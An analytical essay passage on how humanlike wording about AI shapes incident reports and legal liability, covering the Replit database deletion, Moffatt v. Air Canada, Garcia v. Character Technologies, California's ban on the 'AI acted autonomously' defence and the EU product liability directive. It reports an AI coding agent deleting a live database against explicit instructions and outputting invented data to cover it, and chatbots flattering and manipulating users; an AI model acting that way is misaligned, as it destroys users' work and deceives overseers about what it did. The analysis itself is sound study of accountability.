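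The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor and has a common reporting framework. The European Commission wants its own scheme to align with both. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. Development and use are things people do, so the definition includes human actions among the possible causes of harm.

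The monitor's entry on Replit, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has categories for the industry, the affected parties, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for the developer or the deployer. Its AI-written summary presents the coding assistant as the actor throughout. It attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse" without identifying who misused it. It also reports permanent data loss, although Fortune reported that Lemkin had recovered the data. That error could mislead a researcher more than the presentation of the assistant as the actor.

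The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those allegedly harmed separately. For the AWS interruption, Amazon would be listed as both developer and deployer. The term "user error" doesn't make it obvious that Amazon had both roles.

### Rewriting an incident report

Inie, Zukerman and Bender propose replacing humanlike phrases about AI with more literal ones. As Glessmer summarizes their advice, writers should make people the doers or choose verbs that imply less agency, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". They should also replace "answer" with "output" and avoid emotion words. Bender and Inie object even to "ignore", because something that ignores an instruction could presumably have paid attention to it.

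The OECD's summary of the Replit incident is a good candidate for this treatment:

| Original phrase | Objection | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "AI coding assistant" | Compares software to a human role | Coding software |
| "ignored explicit instructions" | Suggests thought | Ran commands that the input had ruled out |
| "deleted a live production database" | Makes the system the doer | Replit's setup let the software delete live data |
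| "fabricated data to cover up the error" | Suggests a motive | The output included invented data |

A full version might read, "Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding software to build an app and had told it to change nothing. Replit had not automatically separated experimental data from live data, and the software ran commands that deleted the live database. Its output included invented data."

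The rewritten version is better than the original because it drops a motive that nobody has established and makes clear what Replit should change. But the second improvement comes from an added fact, the missing separation between databases, which the OECD's summary could have included without changing its verbs. The rewritten version still describes the software as running commands, because no person ran them.

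Applied more strictly, the method would give "Lemkin used Replit's software to delete the database". That is false, because "used ... to" implies a purpose and he had told the software not to change anything. The rewrite works for the students who used ChatGPT, because they meant to get help. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), which found humanlike terms in 32 of 81 conference abstracts about language models, similarly objects to writing that a model "solves" a problem when a researcher uses the model's weights to infer a solution. That description fits when a researcher chose the problem and ran the model, but less well when a coding agent selects its own next command.

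Rewriting agentive descriptions of AI is most justified when they hide a person who made a decision. Bender and Inie argue that such descriptions obscure what the people who build and use these systems do, and they recommend describing algorithms as tools or products that people use. Glessmer has decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. That choice could matter in an incident report, because "tool" directs attention to the user and "product" to the maker. For example, "an engineer misused a tool" would lead an investigator to look at the engineer, while "an engineer had trouble with a product that Amazon built and wanted staff to use every week" would lead them to look at Amazon.

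The main objection to the method is that an autonomous system's goals and choices may be the most useful details to report. An engineer who reads "Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it", if that is what happened, learns that the agent may treat deletion as a way of fixing things and can predict trouble in other places where deleting is quicker than repairing. "The software executed a delete command" is equally true but doesn't help the engineer predict this. "An engineer misconfigured a role" could lead the company to correct one set of permissions and leave the same agent running everywhere else.

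Describing goals this way requires evidence, though not a belief that Kiro has a mind. The Replit agent's output attributed the deletion to "panicking in response to empty queries". An investigator can set aside the claim of panic and test whether the agent is more likely to run destructive commands when a database query returns nothing. This would mean running the agent on a copy of the project, 100 times with normal query results and 100 times with empty ones. If it deleted data once in the first set and 20 times in the second, Replit would have found a fault to fix. If the numbers were about the same, the explanation in the output would have been wrong.

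The pharmacy's report can therefore name whoever or whatever did each thing: "The chatbot matched a misspelled medicine to the wrong drug and told the customer that the combination was safe. The supplier had never tested the chatbot on misspelled names. The pharmacy manager had given Maria Lopez ten seconds to check each answer. The supplier will block answers about names the chatbot can't match, and the manager will give Lopez enough time to check the other answers."

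## Liability disputes and the language of policy

If the customer sues, the pharmacy's report becomes evidence, and the lawyers will describe the events in words that suit their clients. The customer's lawyer might write that the pharmacy used an untested chatbot to give medical advice, while the supplier's lawyer might write that the chatbot produced an answer nobody expected. How much the wording matters depends on what the customer has to prove.

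| Claim | What the customer has to show | How the chatbot's description could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | An "autonomous" chatbot may seem harder to predict |
| Employer's liability | A worker did wrong while doing the job | The court has to accept the chatbot as a kind of worker |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the injury | The court has to accept the chatbot as a product, not a service or speech |
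| Deceptive practices | The company misled consumers | The chatbot's name or job title may itself mislead |

### The argument that companies escape

Critics of humanlike language often claim that it helps companies avoid liability. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that it lets AI companies distance themselves "both legally and ethically" from the harm their products cause. They work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group that has written a model law treating chatbots as products. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr similarly argues that humanizing these systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility.

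According to Brookings, the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy conflates two events, the model's output and an organization's choice to act on it. People make that choice, and they also choose the training data, the objectives and the thresholds. If the wording hides those choices, a regulator may not ask about them.

The best evidence that companies escape liability this way would be a court ruling that a company wasn't liable because its AI had acted alone. In 2025, when California's legislature was considering a ban on that defence, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reported no examples of anyone using it successfully, though it cited one attempt, by an airline. The lack of examples isn't conclusive, since courts had decided few AI cases by then and companies can settle the ones they expect to lose.

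### A refund from Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for a bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

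In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

The case is famous for the argument that Air Canada's chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline may not have used those words. California's analysis attributes them to Air Canada, but they come from Rivers's summary of the airline's position. According to the decision, Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. That argument would normally fail even if a person had typed the reply, because companies are usually liable for what their staff tell customers.

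Rivers called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website", but also described it as if it were an agent, writing that it "suggested" Moffatt could apply later. This wording didn't help the airline. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and gave customers no reason to check one part of its website against another.

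Moffatt is a weak precedent. Tribunal decisions don't bind courts, neither side had an outside lawyer, and Air Canada submitted very little evidence. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's post on Barry Sookman's blog, presents the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A better-prepared company would have described how carefully it tested the chatbot, which could have made the case much closer.

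### If the chatbot counted as staff

Some of the labels that worry critics could increase companies' liability. In law, an *agent* is someone who acts for another person or company, the *principal*, under the principal's control. Employers are generally liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. A principal may also have to honour an agent's promise if the principal gave customers good reason to think the agent had the authority to make it.

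Describing a chatbot as a tool, as critics recommend, can be better for the company that uses it. Suppose the pharmacy tested its chatbot as thoroughly as possible, and it still gave a customer a dangerous answer. If the law treats the chatbot as a tool and holds the pharmacy liable only for negligence, the customer may get nothing from the pharmacy, but if the law treats the chatbot like an employee, the pharmacy may have to pay anyway. A pharmacy that introduces the chatbot as "Rosa, your refunds adviser" may also find it harder to deny that Rosa could approve a refund.

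Giving an AI a job title wouldn't settle who is liable, because courts look at the actual relationship. Under agency law, employers also usually aren't liable when an employee pursues a private purpose unrelated to the job. A company whose coding agent broke into someone else's computers might argue that the agent had gone beyond its work. That argument makes little sense for a tool, which has no purposes of its own.

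Legal scholars disagree about whether to apply these rules to software. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that courts could treat a program as its operator's legal agent without treating it as a person. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that some legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended, so a company might escape those rules if the harmful act was done by an AI that had no intentions. They would judge the AI's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and organizations that use it to those standards.

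The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, takes the opposite view. It treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and a program's malfunction as legally no different from any other instrument's. There are also practical objections, since a program can't agree to act for someone or owe them loyalty. An employer is also usually liable only if the employee did something wrong, so courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot.

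One American case points towards wider liability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the company was an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge reasoned that the software took part in hiring decisions rather than only applying the employers' criteria. That description helped the claims proceed, although the alleged agent was Workday itself, not its software, and the ruling came early in the case.

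### California bans an excuse

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill passed the Assembly in its final form by 78 votes to none and became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

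The law is narrow partly because two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI behaved, even if it was relevant to what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, or who else was at fault. The final law expressly allows evidence on all three.

The pharmacy's supplier therefore can't defend itself in California by arguing that the chatbot acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot confusing those two medicines, or that the pharmacy changed the settings. Much of the evidence for the banned argument could also support the permitted ones, so courts will have to decide when explaining the AI's behaviour amounts to blaming the AI. The ban may matter most for a defendant that was plainly careless and has no other defence.

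When the AI was ruled out as a culprit, mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study did not shift all of its blame to the company.

### Legal personhood

A *legal person* can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, partly to protect their owners. If a chatbot became a legal person with no money, an injured customer could win a case against it and collect nothing. California's analysis quotes an article by Michael Duffy that warns against such a change because companies that profited from AI might avoid paying for the harm it does.

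Some states have passed laws to prevent AI from being recognized as a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognize AI, or a similarly broad list of other things, as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient.

These measures address a possible future, since American law doesn't currently treat an AI as a person. They also don't ensure that anyone pays for the harm an AI causes. A tree isn't a legal person, for example, yet if it falls and causes damage, the landowner may owe nothing if it had looked healthy. AI personhood wouldn't necessarily free a company from liability, because human employees are legal persons and their employers are still liable for what they do. The danger would come from giving an AI personhood without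 making its owner or operator liable.

### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union's revised product liability rules, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, so the question of who acted has become less important. Software and AI now count as products, according to the law firm Covington (2025). An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a link between them.

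*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that courts can presume a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith notes elsewhere that companies can't use contracts to exclude liability for defective software.

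A version of the autonomy argument could survive in the "development risk" defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release couldn't have revealed the defect. An AI company might use this defence for behaviour that no known test would have found. Member states can restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it altogether.

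The member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another twelve countries had drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't invoke the directive itself against a private company.

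The directive also does not cover some common losses. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. Moffatt lost only money, so a European passenger in the same position would need another kind of claim, such as one under the national contract and fault rules that the directive leaves in place.

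A second European law might have helped with such claims. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

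Comparing AI to a charger presents it as a product with a maker, as EPIC recommends. But the rules that cover the charger will also cover an AI that injures someone, once national laws are in place. The dispute is about harm outside those rules, such as lost money, and calling the AI a product won't extend the rules to cover it.

### Whether a chatbot's output is a product or speech

In the United States, the legal status of software is less settled, and companies can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Both questions came up after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become deeply attached to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character on Character A.I., an app that lets users talk to invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's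 maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, rather than arguing that the characters' words were its own protected speech. Courthouse News reports that the company cited failed lawsuits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, it also argued that Garcia's demands would violate users' right to interact with the chatbots.

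*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares this strategy to the passive voice, because Character AI can argue that users have a right to the content without saying who creates it. Goldman, a law professor, sees the attraction, since a company that doesn't call itself the publisher can deny being one in a later defamation case. But he thinks Character AI gave up some of its strongest arguments. If he is right, the company tried unsuccessfully to benefit from leaving out the doer, which is closer to saying "the candle toppled" than to blaming the chatbot.

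In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights. Goldman objects that nobody had claimed the chatbot was a person, since Garcia had sued companies, which do have such rights.

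Conway drew on an opinion in which the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett considered software that removes posts from a social network. If the owners write a rule against a certain message, the software carries out their choice. If they "hand the reins" to an AI and ask it to remove whatever is hateful, it is less clear that a human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character A.I. was more like the second case. The more a company's AI seems to decide for itself, the harder it may be for the company to claim the output as its own speech, so describing the AI as an agent would weaken this defence.

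For product liability, Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design defects included missing age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms, such as typing "Uhm" and appearing to stammer. Anthropomorphic design could therefore help to establish that a product was defective, although it did not raise general trust in the experiments with a chatbot called Alex.

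Goldman calls the distinction between a chatbot's design and its output "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. For example, "uhm" is both a word on the screen and a feature that somebody designed. But abandoning the distinction would mean either treating everything a chatbot outputs as a product or protecting every design choice as speech, and both have obvious problems. At least some defects, such as a missing age check, are easy to separate from what the characters say.

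Garcia also cited humanlike labels in her claim about deceptive practices, pointing to characters called "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and to others that insisted they were real people. Goldman thinks these are part of a game, not advertising. Whether or not Goldman is right, the labels gave Garcia a basis for her claim and did not protect the company.

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes the ruling's treatment of the First Amendment as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties later settled confidentially, according to swspeech.pages.dev, so no higher court will resolve these questions in this case.

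### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Its claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). On 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful. This claim depends on OpenAI's own statements, so it largely avoids the question of whether a chatbot is a product or a speaker. As in California's case against Tesla, regulators are treating a company's description of its AI as the offence.

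The officials bringing these cases freely describe ChatGPT as an agent. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that "Sam Altman and ChatGPT have chosen the AI race" over children's safety. His office's written announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), instead attributes the conduct to the company, alleging that it knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of hurting children and ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". AsiaOne's news report *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes the chatbot itself as violating consumer protection law.

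The states sued the company anyway. The sentence "ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice" may even help them, because it describes a harm that contradicts OpenAI's assurances. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that uses EPIC's preferred word, describing the protections for young people that the company has built "into our product". A press statement isn't a legal concession, and OpenAI could still argue in court that ChatGPT is a service. But neither side's everyday wording matches what critics would predict.

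The states also cite ChatGPT's humanlike behaviour as evidence, arguing that its flattery and imitation of emotion show that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also cite "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intentions. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The agents' autonomy is part of that accusation, because a company that knows its system may act unpredictably has more reason to contain it. Stanciuc reports that Altman himself has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

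### Which verbs a statute should use

Brookings advises legislators to describe AI systems with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and to reserve "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends naming the organizations involved. For example, a law might replace "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that specifies the contractor, the developer of the face-matching algorithm it uses, and the thresholds.

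As in incident reports, naming the organizations seems to matter more than the choice of verb. California's ban defines AI as a system with some "level of autonomy" that can "infer" how to generate outputs. Critics might dislike that wording, but the next sentence names the people who can't use that autonomy as an excuse. A law could avoid every humanlike verb and still leave unclear who has to test the system.

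Reserving "decide" for people could also create a loophole. Suppose a law requires lenders to explain any decision to reject a loan application, and defines a decision as something a person or institution makes. A lender whose software rejects applications automatically might argue that it made no decision about any particular applicant. The drafters could prevent this by making the lender responsible for every rejection, whether or not an employee reviewed it. Precise wording is more useful in purchasing contracts, where a maximum error rate sets a standard that the phrase "recognizes faces" does not.

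### The missing jury experiment

Nobody seems to have published a mock-jury experiment that changes only the description of an AI and measures the damages jurors award. Of the nearest studies, the candle experiments involved no AI, the Dr. A.I. study had no questions about money, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording.

A direct test could use the pharmacy case. Every mock juror would read the same facts about the testing, the warning and the injury, and every version would name the pharmacy and its supplier. Half the jurors would read that "the pharmacy's chatbot told the customer" the medicines were safe together, and the other half that "the pharmacy used its chatbot to tell the customer" they were safe together. The jurors would then decide whether the pharmacy was liable and how much it should pay. The verdict form would leave out the chatbot, as a real one normally would.

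Even a clear effect in that experiment might disappear in court. Real jurors hear both sides, so the customer's lawyer can replace "the chatbot told" with "the pharmacy used". Jurors also get legal instructions and discuss the case with one another, which could correct a first impression or spread it. To include discussion, researchers would have to compare whole juries. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 verdicts per version, so two versions with six-person juries would need 2 × 390 × 6 = 4,680 people. A smaller first study could test individuals after they read opening statements from both sides, randomly varying each lawyer's wording separately.
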